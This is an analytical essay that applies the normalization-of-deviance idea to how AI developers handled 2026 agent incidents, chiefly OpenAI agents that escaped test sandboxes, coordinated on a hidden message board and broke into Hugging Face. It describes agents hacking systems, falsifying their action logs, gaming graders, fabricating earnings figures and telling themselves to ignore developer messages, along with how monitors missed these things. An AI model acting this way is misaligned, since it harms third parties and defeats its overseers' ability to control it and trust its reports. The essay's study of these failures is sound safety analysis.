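In the first case, normalization is associated with a risk of disaster about 80 times as high, so a regulator should look for it everywhere. In the second, the risk is 1 percent with or without normalization, so finding it does not help predict a disaster. Someone who studied only the ten disasters could not tell the two cases apart.

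Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. There is good reason to doubt the second, because an organization that stops investigating damage will miss some damage that matters. But harmless normalization is probably common. According to one paper on the oil and gas industry that Sedlar and colleagues reviewed, shortcuts rarely lead to serious safety problems and often help a company meet its targets. People keep taking shortcuts for the same reasons.

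To estimate how often accepted anomalies lead to disaster, researchers would have to pick organizations before knowing how they turned out, record every recurring anomaly and how managers handled it, and then wait, which might take decades for rare disasters. It would be quicker to use the shuttle program's files to trace a random sample of all the anomalies it accepted, including the many that never hurt anyone.

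## How AI developers have handled recurring anomalies: incident reports

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests, entered other organizations' computers or concealed what they had done. The disclosures include dates, alerts and decisions, so outsiders can compare what staff saw with how they responded, as Vaughan did with NASA's files. The most detailed record comes from OpenAI, whose agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

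### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, which evaluates how well a model can exploit software weaknesses. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI turned off the safeguards that block hacking in its public products. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. But all the agents could fetch software from the same internal server, and they found ways to use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

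OpenAI stated in its technical report of 26 August that the agents then ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of this activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, played a smaller part.

The attack harmed Hugging Face, but the immediate damage was limited. Booth (2026) pointed out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behavior inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. The attack was also a near miss for something more serious.

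The table shows what OpenAI's staff noticed and what they did about it, according to the technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network; responders traced this to an ExploitGym run and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
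| 4–5 July | The server went down; responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | Took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 6–7 July | No new signal | Reported a flaw to the server software's maker, brought a rebuilt server into use and resumed cybersecurity tests |
| 8–13 July | Nothing; agents set up a new message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
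| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | An alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems; investigators connected it to Hugging Face | Stopped the ExploitGym runs and informed Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Disclosed the incident publicly |
| 23–25 July | | Shut down the family of research models and stopped all training of the main one |

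Nearly eight weeks passed between the internal team's observation and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. By then the break-in had been over for six days. Hugging Face had gone to the police without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI had contacted it as a possible fellow victim.

### What happened to the early signals

The late-May observation seems not to have spread beyond the team that made it. OpenAI wrote that the message board's existence, and the significance of agents communicating with each other, "were not apparent" to the leaders who handled the July outage. Yet only eight days earlier, responders had traced the June alert to agents using a message board. Two groups of staff had therefore seen the board before security leaders had to interpret the outage.

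This looks like structural secrecy. The people watching the agents' behavior and the people protecting the network had different jobs, and each group saw part of the problem, though nobody appears to have hidden anything. OpenAI's security leaders seem to have had no summary of what the agents had been doing since May, whereas a NASA manager at a top-level readiness review got a two-page summary of the O-ring damage.

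The decision on 27 June is the clearest case of staff accepting an anomaly. Responders knew that agents were communicating through an improvised channel and using the server to move around the network, but let the run continue. OpenAI has not published their reasons. They may have thought that scanning a network was normal for agents whose task was to hack something, in which case the alert was what Vaughan would call a routine signal. It is hard to tell whether the on-call staff's advice was careless, or just looks careless after the break-in, without knowing how many alerts they dealt with that week and how many turned out to be harmless.

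OpenAI took the outage on 5 July more seriously. Responders found a local cause, fixed it and resumed testing, much as the booster engineers had responded to O-ring damage. They blocked the flaw that had given agents control of the server and removed the shared credentials the agents had used. Rebuilding the server also wiped the message board, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this as a side effect. Tests restarted on 7 July, and by the next day agents had regained internet access and started a new board.

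The repairs closed one route out of the sandbox but did not address the agents' tendency to look for ways out. Marshall had made a similar mistake in July 1985, when it responded to a failed nozzle seal by improving the leak check. Both organizations had a reasonable explanation and made a real fix, but they resumed operations before they understood why the system had behaved as it did.

The initial classification of the attack may have contributed to this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company at first understood the attack mainly as a security issue, and only later as a result of misalignment, meaning that the models had pursued their tasks in ways their developers did not intend. Investigators who treat an intrusion as a security problem will look for the vulnerability that allowed it, while those who treat it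 as misalignment will also ask what the model learned in training.

### Training that rewarded the behavior

Much of an agent's behavior comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward when an automated grader marks an attempt as successful. The reward makes the model more likely to repeat what it did. A model is reward hacking when it earns the reward in a way the developer did not intend.

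After the attack, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for doing things they weren't allowed to do. It had asked one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took far more control of the system than the task required, changed the time and also received a reward.

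This kind of probing became more common during a training run that helped produce the main research model. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. Someone who tracked only the overall rate would have seen nothing new, as with the depth of O-ring erosion.

The agents that set up the second message board on 8 July had trained during the weeks when the first board and the forbidden internet access were available. OpenAI thinks this training probably made the idea of setting up a board more obvious to them, though it does not claim to have proved that the training taught them to do it again. If it did have this effect, leaving the anomaly alone in May and June made the model more likely to repeat it, as well as letting staff get used to it.

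OpenAI called the attack an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. But the impossible tasks do not seem to have been rare. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 specific tasks out of the 898 in ExploitGym, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The first incidents in May also began with tasks that agents could not complete, because they could not reach the files they needed. OpenAI wrote that the scale of its training runs makes it difficult to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended.

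OpenAI did this review itself, using monitoring tools it had adjusted after the fact to catch this behavior. Adjusting the tools was a sensible way to find more examples, but staff in May would have had a harder time finding them. A rising rate during training also does not prove that the rewards caused the attack.

### What METR and Redwood examined

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to investigate the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Some identified the attack as outside their assigned task and joined anyway.

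METR and OpenAI gave somewhat different accounts of the motive. OpenAI said that a primary driver was the agents' attempts to find solutions online. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out the answers, but they expected the scorer to also check whether they had obtained them legitimately. OpenAI had not included that check, so the attack gained them nothing. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

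The investigators also found that agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions. The agents succeeded in about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, always on a small scale. They were trying to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators, but people relied on the same records to find out what had happened.

This independent evidence was valuable but incomplete. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read came from 7 July or later. Their scope excluded the training incidents in May, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's handling of the incident. They therefore had no mandate to find out who had seen the message board in May or why on-call staff had let the June run continue.

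OpenAI could also remove nonpublic information from the report, although METR said the text explained any removal that was important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR admitted that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators had affected some of its judgment calls in editing, but it stood by its conclusions. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps.

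The public knows the staff's side of the story only from OpenAI's own account and from leaks. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report about two employees who had e-mailed top executives with concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, no new security measures followed.

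Marcus compares this to the Ford Pinto case. The exchange is good evidence of schedule pressure and shows that at least some concerns reached the executives. It is weaker evidence that they knowingly gambled, because they may have thought the sandboxes were secure, as NASA's managers thought the joints were.

### Incidents beyond Hugging Face

The attack was unusually severe, but agents had been ignoring limits for some time. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from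 its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if the companies had applied it.

After July, other developers checked their own records. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also published an incident report on unsanctioned behavior by agents during cybersecurity tests.

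*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 26 September, lists several more incidents involving OpenAI's agents. The agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack other sites, including some US government sites.

These cases were a small part of what the companies were investigating. Mills also cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behavior. They included successful and failed attempts to get around restrictions, and most had caused no known harm. Some came from tests in which the companies deliberately tried to make models misbehave.

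A total like this is hard to interpret without the number of runs. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs in one set of experiments. At that rate, a developer would see 10,000 attempts in about 670,000 runs, and Mills's sources said that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. Anthropic designed those tasks to be unsolvable without escaping, so the rate in ordinary use is probably different. Still, tens of thousands of episodes could come from a small fraction of all runs. Nobody can investigate that many one at a time, so whoever sorts them into serious and trivial cases makes most of the important decisions.

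### The wiki and the choice of category

OpenAI's handling of another incident shows why this sorting matters. In early September, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German-language wiki to trade answers on a timed test. The agents had written about 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. In a letter to the company, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited researchers who thought OpenAI had known by June and had tried to cut off the agents' access.

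OpenAI said it had treated the wiki incident as misalignment similar to cases it had already shared, while it had handled the attack on Hugging Face through its usual process for security incidents. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company "stayed quiet about it for weeks."

This resembles NASA's use of the label "in-family" for familiar problems. OpenAI's comparison may have been fair, since posts on a dormant website did little harm compared with breaking into a company. But resemblance to earlier cases is a weak reason to treat a new case as minor when nobody has yet explained the earlier ones. Relying on resemblance can also shift what counts as normal, because each case a company labels familiar makes the next one look more familiar.

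Outsiders found more than OpenAI had disclosed. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding more sites where agents had gathered.

### OpenAI's new rules

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that uploaded task data to public websites without asking the user, and others that tried to conceal mistakes during training. One model looked for other people's access credentials, then made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. An unreleased model wrote instructions to itself to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found these instructions in 27 of the model's summaries of its own work.

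OpenAI also announced a reporting process. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks:

- Cases that are ready for disclosure become public within six business days.
- Cases that need a minor investigation become public within 12 business days.
- Larger investigations, generally complex cases involving other organizations, take longer.

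An employee who thinks a case should be public but is overruled can take it to senior leadership. OpenAI says it will favor disclosure even when it is unsure how significant an incident is, although legal and security obligations may delay the details.

The deadlines make it harder for a case to sit in a queue until people lose interest. But OpenAI's own staff still choose the track, and the final appeal is to the company's leaders. Those leaders have an interest in how the company looks, and if the New York Times account is accurate, top executives had already turned down two employees who raised concerns about monitoring.

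A dispute over how OpenAI treats safety staff also remains unresolved. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company fired people who had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. Three former employees published a letter responding to allegations about their dismissal, and OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement. Whatever the reasons for the firings, current employees may consider what happened when deciding whether to flag a problem.

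A less publicized rule in OpenAI's technical report may matter more. When teams receive one of the most serious alerts from the company's automated monitors, OpenAI expects them to pause the flagged activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitors now read both the reasoning that models write out as they work and the actions they take, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour.

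The new rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which is where Boisjoly needed it on the night before the Challenger launch. On 27 June, staff advised that there was no need to stop. Under the new rule, if the alert counted as serious enough, they would have had to show that it was safe to continue. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

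The rule's strength depends on how OpenAI defines a serious alert, and the company was still working on its severity levels when it published the report. If most alerts turn out to be false, staff will have good reason to raise the threshold. They could raise it gradually, and each change might be sensible on its own.

### Did the developers normalize deviance?

The case for normalization is strongest for the period before the attack. OpenAI's staff saw agents communicating and reaching the internet in May, saw the message board again in June and found a compromised server in July. Each time, testing continued or soon resumed. Senator Blumenthal's letter repeats a quote from Time magazine in which an unnamed OpenAI employee, drawing a contrast with the outside world's surprise, said that "related incidents have been happening for a while."

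The developers had also known about milder forms of cheating for years. In its evaluations, METR had found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and it included only the most interesting in its list of 44 incidents. OpenAI described reward hacking as a long-standing problem across the field and wrote that it had fixed the vast majority of the cases it had seen. Staff who regularly dealt with such cases might see an agent's note on a server as one more of them.

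But gaps in the record make this hard to prove. Vaughan could trace the change in NASA's standard from "no erosion" to "within experience base" through signed documents. Nobody has published a similar series of documents from OpenAI, and the main events took about two months instead of years. Staff may also have been unaware of some of the behavior they seem to have accepted, since OpenAI admitted that its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused more on internal coding than on research workloads.

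Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, favor an explanation closer to neglect. They report that AI safety researchers mostly saw the incidents as a crisis of alignment, while security practitioners mostly saw companies failing to take basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan side with the practitioners on what went wrong at OpenAI, arguing that known control methods, which limit what an agent can do whether or not it is well behaved, would have prevented the attack. They think these methods will need further research to be enough for more capable agents, and they want companies to change how they are organized so that staff use them.

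Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that they had been too confident that companies would take basic control precautions. This carries some weight because they have generally been skeptical of claims that AI is about to escape human control. Their explanation, however, does not rule out normalization. Neglect could explain why OpenAI lacked good monitoring in May, but not why staff who had found the message board in June let the run continue.

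The companies' behavior after July is harder to reconcile with normalization. OpenAI stopped training the research model, quarantined it and published a long account of its failures. In September it paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to Mills. Anthropic stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems after disclosing its own breaches on 30 July, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. These decisions slowed the companies in a competitive business.

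Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the company was worried about hackers misusing it, which is a different problem from agents misbehaving on their own. It released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the delay. Senator Blumenthal complained in his letter that OpenAI did so while acknowledging that Astra was "less monitorable". The September pause came only after days of reports about leaked user images and attempts to enter government websites.

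NASA also grounded the shuttle for 32 months after Challenger, even though it had normalized O-ring damage before the accident. Organizations usually react strongly to visible accidents, so their response to an anomaly that harms nobody and draws little attention is more informative. Before July, OpenAI usually responded to such anomalies by fixing the immediate problem, if it did anything, and carrying on. Anthropic's decision to stop its cybersecurity tests is the best evidence on the other side, because the company halted a whole category of work instead of fixing one fault. But it made that decision within three weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, when the whole industry was under scrutiny, so it is too early to tell if it will respond the same way once the attention has passed.

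On balance, OpenAI's record from May to July fits a mild form of normalization, combined with poor communication between teams. Staff could let a test continue if they thought this kind of misbehavior was familiar and could be dealt with later, even if they did not believe that agents should be on the internet. The best evidence is that OpenAI resumed testing before it had investigated why its agents kept trying to get out. It found the rewards in its training records only after the attack.

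Kapoor and Narayanan see a hopeful side to the incidents. The agents' behavior became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely. This is a reasonable argument that society has not yet normalized such behavior. Inside a company, though, people can treat early, harmless incidents as a warning or as a reason to relax, as the near-miss experiments showed. Mills found both attitudes at OpenAI, where some people regarded the attack as a one-off, while other executives and researchers doubted that companies could prevent all such behavior.

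### The limits of voluntary disclosure

Nearly all of this evidence reached the public because a company chose to release it, a journalist found it, or an agent left traces on someone else's website. It cannot show how often agents misbehave, because companies rarely publish the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. It also cannot show whether the problem is getting worse, since a company that improves its monitoring will report more incidents even if its agents behave no differently.

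The record is especially misleading for comparing developers. Of the 44 incidents in METR's list, 18 came from METR's own evaluations, two from companies that asked to remain anonymous and 24 from public documents. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, supplied 21 of those 24. This is probably because Anthropic published more about its incidents, and it does not show that its agents behaved worse than Google's or Meta's. METR also warned that it could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had missed or decided not to report.

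Legal risk gives companies another reason to be selective. By the time OpenAI published its technical report, Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena, other states had asked the company to preserve documents, and outside lawyers were helping with its response. In the report, OpenAI is frank about the agents and the technical failures but gives almost no account of what individual employees thought or said. Vaughan had much more material because the Challenger commission could demand NASA's documents.

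METR has proposed that companies log incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, these researchers would need to run the models themselves, search the training data and interview staff. They would try to establish what the agents did, which safeguards were active and how training had produced the behavior. METR's two main areas of investigation do not include why staff who saw earlier incidents let the work continue, although the interviews could cover this.

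## Does the shuttle model fit AI development? Comparative arguments and published safety rules

OpenAI's handling of its agents in 2026 resembled NASA's handling of the O-rings in some ways, but two organizations can make similar mistakes for different reasons. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for a deeper similarity in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They argue that AI companies are predisposed to drift toward failure however capable their systems become, and that a company can complete all its safety processes and still drift.

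### Four mechanisms and three accidents

Barkett and colleagues describe four mechanisms behind normalized deviance. Three are familiar from NASA: false assurance from prior success, structural secrecy, and production pressure, which shifts the burden of proof onto people who urge caution. The fourth is the erosion of independent oversight as regulators and the companies they regulate become collaborators.

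Barkett and colleagues use Challenger to illustrate production pressure and false assurance. They illustrate structural secrecy with the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open in 1979 and confusing instruments misled the operators. Staff there had for years handled minor anomalies informally instead of reporting them. Their example of the erosion of oversight is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed once in 2018 and again in 2019. Boeing had gradually given a flight-control program called MCAS more authority and let it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Boeing employees also did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

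Barkett and colleagues find all four mechanisms in AI development. Companies compete with each other, as do the United States and China. When a model passes its tests and causes no disaster after release, developers feel more confident about the next one. Safety researchers and product teams work separately, with different information and incentives. Companies also write, run and enforce their own safety tests, much as Boeing helped certify its own aircraft.

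The Boeing comparison is the easiest part to check. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and senior leadership can approve or reject its advice. The board's safety committee oversees the process, but nobody outside the company has a veto.

The claim about production pressure has less support. Barkett and colleagues write that the burden of proof in AI has shifted in a way "structurally identical" to what happened at NASA. Three of the four works they cite for this date from 2018 or earlier, before any company had a product like ChatGPT to release, so they can't show how today's companies make decisions. OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to let a flagged test continue is better evidence. Barkett and colleagues also use Sedlar and colleagues' review of 33 studies to argue that the same dynamics appear in every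 high-risk industry, but that review only included papers already about normalization.

They acknowledge other weaknesses. Their three cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure. They say they have no "smoking gun", because the full evidence appears only after a disaster, and that everything they describe would also fit companies learning under difficult conditions. They also treat companies and state AI programs as much the same, though the two have different incentives.

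### Ordinary harms and known weaknesses

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reach similar conclusions from safety science, the study of accidents in complex systems. (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy.) They identify six lessons from past disasters that AI companies have yet to learn. The lessons are that organizations underestimate risks, reward growth over safety, work in a permanent rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and blame users and operators for failures that the design made possible.

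Unlike Barkett and colleagues, they reject the idea of AI as an existential risk. They think worrying about artificial general intelligence and other hypothetical inventions distracts from systems that already hurt people. One of their examples is a healthcare model that underestimated how much care Black patients needed because its developers used past spending as a measure of illness.

The disagreement is mostly about which harms deserve attention. None of the six lessons depends on how large the harm is, so someone who worries about artificial general intelligence can accept them all. The lesson about safe parts also fits the attack on Hugging Face, where agents escaped through a server that OpenAI provided for routine software downloads.

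In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to the narrower problem of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document and an AI model that reads the text follows them. Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025) quotes Rehberger's argument that companies let unreliable models take consequential actions, and then relax their precautions or skip human oversight because "it worked last time." According to a summary on daily.dev, Rehberger points out that Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all acknowledge such weaknesses but release the systems anyway under competitive pressure.

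This resembles the O-rings after 1983, when NASA had formally recorded that the joint had no reliable backup and kept flying. The AI case is worse in one way, because attackers can choose when to strike, while cold weather came by chance. A year without incidents may therefore only mean that nobody has tried very hard. However, companies that publicly warn of a weakness are still aware of it, so some of what Rehberger describes may be a conscious decision to accept a risk, partly on behalf of customers.

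### What is the deviance from?

NASA's engineers started with a written standard that hot gas should never reach the O-rings. Many AI behaviors have no such standard. A developer may want its model to be honest without deciding how many misleading answers would be too many. Barkett and colleagues concede that the line between a worrying anomaly and normal behavior is often unclear in AI, and add that where no mature standard exists, usual industry practice becomes the baseline.

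Other limits are as clear as NASA's. An agent that gets online after its developer denied it internet access has broken a limit the developer set. Many of the incidents of 2026 were of this type, so the shuttle comparison fits them well. It fits less well when a model flatters users or exaggerates what it has done.

The companies' safety frameworks do little to fill this gap, because their main thresholds are based on what a model can do, not on anomalies in what it has done. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended computers. OpenAI must then have stronger safeguards before releasing the model, even if nothing has gone wrong.

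OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks a risk only if it meets five conditions, including being measurable and severe. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework therefore covers only specific, named dangers. OpenAI put models' tendency to undermine their safeguards in separate "research categories", for which it had not yet set thresholds.

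The missing standards weaken the analogy as a diagnosis, since nobody can show that staff drifted away from a limit they never set. The lack of standards probably also makes the danger worse in practice, because a critic inside an AI company may have no rule to quote, whereas the Columbia investigators could quote NASA's rule against debris to show how far the agency had strayed from it.

### Tests that a model can recognize

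Thiokol measured O-ring erosion to a thousandth of an inch, and being tested did not change how a ring performed. An AI model, however, may detect that it is being tested and act differently. OpenAI's framework calls this sandbagging when it makes the results of a safety or capability test misleading. The framework then prescribes finding a test method that overcomes the problem, or else assuming a cautiously high estimate of what the model can do.

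Tests can also become uninformative without any deception. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Anthropic (2026) described a similar problem with biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, which was not enough to show that they were dangerous. Laboratory trials could give better evidence, but took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in.

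This difference from the shuttle makes the danger worse. NASA misread mostly sound measurements, whereas an AI developer could interpret its results carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion because the results were misleading.

But AI developers can observe things that NASA could not. The booster engineers could inspect a joint only after the flight, whereas a developer can run a model thousands of times and record every action. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that inspects a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, the model produces. The system adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for whatever it monitors.

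Such tools help only if a developer uses them in the right place. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped in July because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

### New models and old safety records

Shuttle flights differed, but they shared most of a design, whereas each major AI model has new abilities and often new ways of going wrong. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that until then "our models' own limitations" had given it confidence that they were safe to release in the areas it tracked. If that is right, years of releases without a catastrophe showed that weak models were safe but very little about strong ones, just as warm-weather launches gave almost no evidence about the safety of a launch at 31 degrees.

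The weaker a safety record is as evidence, the more dangerous it is to rely on. But AI developers have a more obvious reason than NASA had to distrust their record. OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that it may need safeguards against harms "that have never been realized." Barkett and colleagues want companies to go further and require positive evidence of safety for each new generation of models, whatever happened with the last one.

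However, a sensible written policy may not change how people feel about risk. In the near-miss experiments, participants took more risks after a lucky escape even when they knew the odds. Staff who have seen ten models released without disaster will probably worry less about the eleventh, even if it is far more capable.

### Companies that know the Challenger story

Barkett and colleagues concede that people in AI are much more aware of these risks than people at NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. AI companies employ large safety teams and publish research on how their own systems could fail, which weakens the analogy. But awareness did not stop NASA from accepting the foam strikes, even though it knew the Challenger story well.

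Kroll and colleagues help explain why awareness may not be enough. They cite experiments in which having a team member play devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was insincere or colleagues regarded it as a formality. A critic also needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. The Challenger engineers were allowed to object, but the launch went ahead.

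Kroll and colleagues think it helps if leaders agree in advance which concerns will be decisive. Their example is the "error budget" used by teams that keep large internet services running. Managers set the amount of downtime they will tolerate, and engineers can hold back new features when a service has used it up. Executives can usually overrule the engineers, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and requires a written review afterward. Safety frameworks could work in a similar way, if companies follow them even when it is inconvenient.

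The critics' independence at OpenAI is in dispute. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists. In November the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations, including METR, would evaluate its models and safeguards on site. They could learn much more than the panels that visited NASA periodically, but finding a problem would not by itself give them the power to stop a release.

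### How the published rules have changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Anthropic organized its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards required once a model became capable enough. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures, as quoted by PC Gamer. OpenAI originally said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025).

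The table shows the main changes since then.

| Date | Rules | What changed | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Looser: evaluations every six months instead of three | To avoid rushed, lower-quality tests |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | More detailed: a new threshold for helping state weapons programs, and two for AI research instead of one | To clarify which capabilities need stronger safeguards |
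| Apr 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Mixed: "low" and "medium" levels dropped; a clause about competitors added; more attention to misaligned models | More frequent releases, more capable models and more experience |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Looser: more types of insider excluded from a security standard | Described as a minor revision |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Replaced: pause commitment removed; public goals, regular risk reports and some external review added | Ambiguous tests, the political climate and safeguards too hard for one company |
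| Early Apr 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | Clarified: AI research threshold defined more precisely; the company remains free to pause | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| Late Apr 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | Tighter: its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None in its public log |
| May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Revised: threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | To track the threat better |
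| Aug 2026 | OpenAI, ahead of a new version | Tighter: wider monitoring and stronger isolation of risky work | The Hugging Face attack and a more capable model, Astra |

In October 2024, after finishing a round of evaluations three days late, Anthropic doubled the interval between rounds from three months to six. The company disclosed the delay itself, along with three other shortfalls, and said the extra days had improved the tests. That may be true, but a three-day delay is a weak reason to double the interval.

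Kroll and colleagues describe a much worse case of changing a check after an unwelcome result. When a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed it was vulnerable to rising interest rates, its risk staff responded by changing the assumptions in their model. About two and a half years later, the bank failed after losses tied to rising rates set off a run. Anthropic had a better reason for its change and explained it publicly.

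Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it put its ASL-3 safeguards into use and had to meet the standard. The only insiders the standard had explicitly excluded from the threats it covered were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone compromised by a state.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the most significant update to the policy so far. Anthropic replaced its commitments to pause with safety goals that it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and it now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argued that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that some of the safeguards for its highest levels might be impossible without collective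 action. It cited a RAND report that called the strongest level of security for a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) "currently not possible." Anthropic was blunter in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, which mentioned "heightened competition".

The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Anthropic had already argued that it could have kept the old structure by making the higher levels easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. This is a fair point, because an openly abandoned promise misleads the public less than one that a company has quietly made meaningless. But while outsiders can learn about a danger from risk reports, the reports don't require the company to stop.

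OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework is harder to classify. The company can now release a model with "High" capabilities once it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, which may be no looser than the old rule if the safeguards work. It also now requires safeguards against misaligned models for some internal uses. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, praises this addition but concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Coggins and colleagues (2025) go further, titling their analysis *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*.

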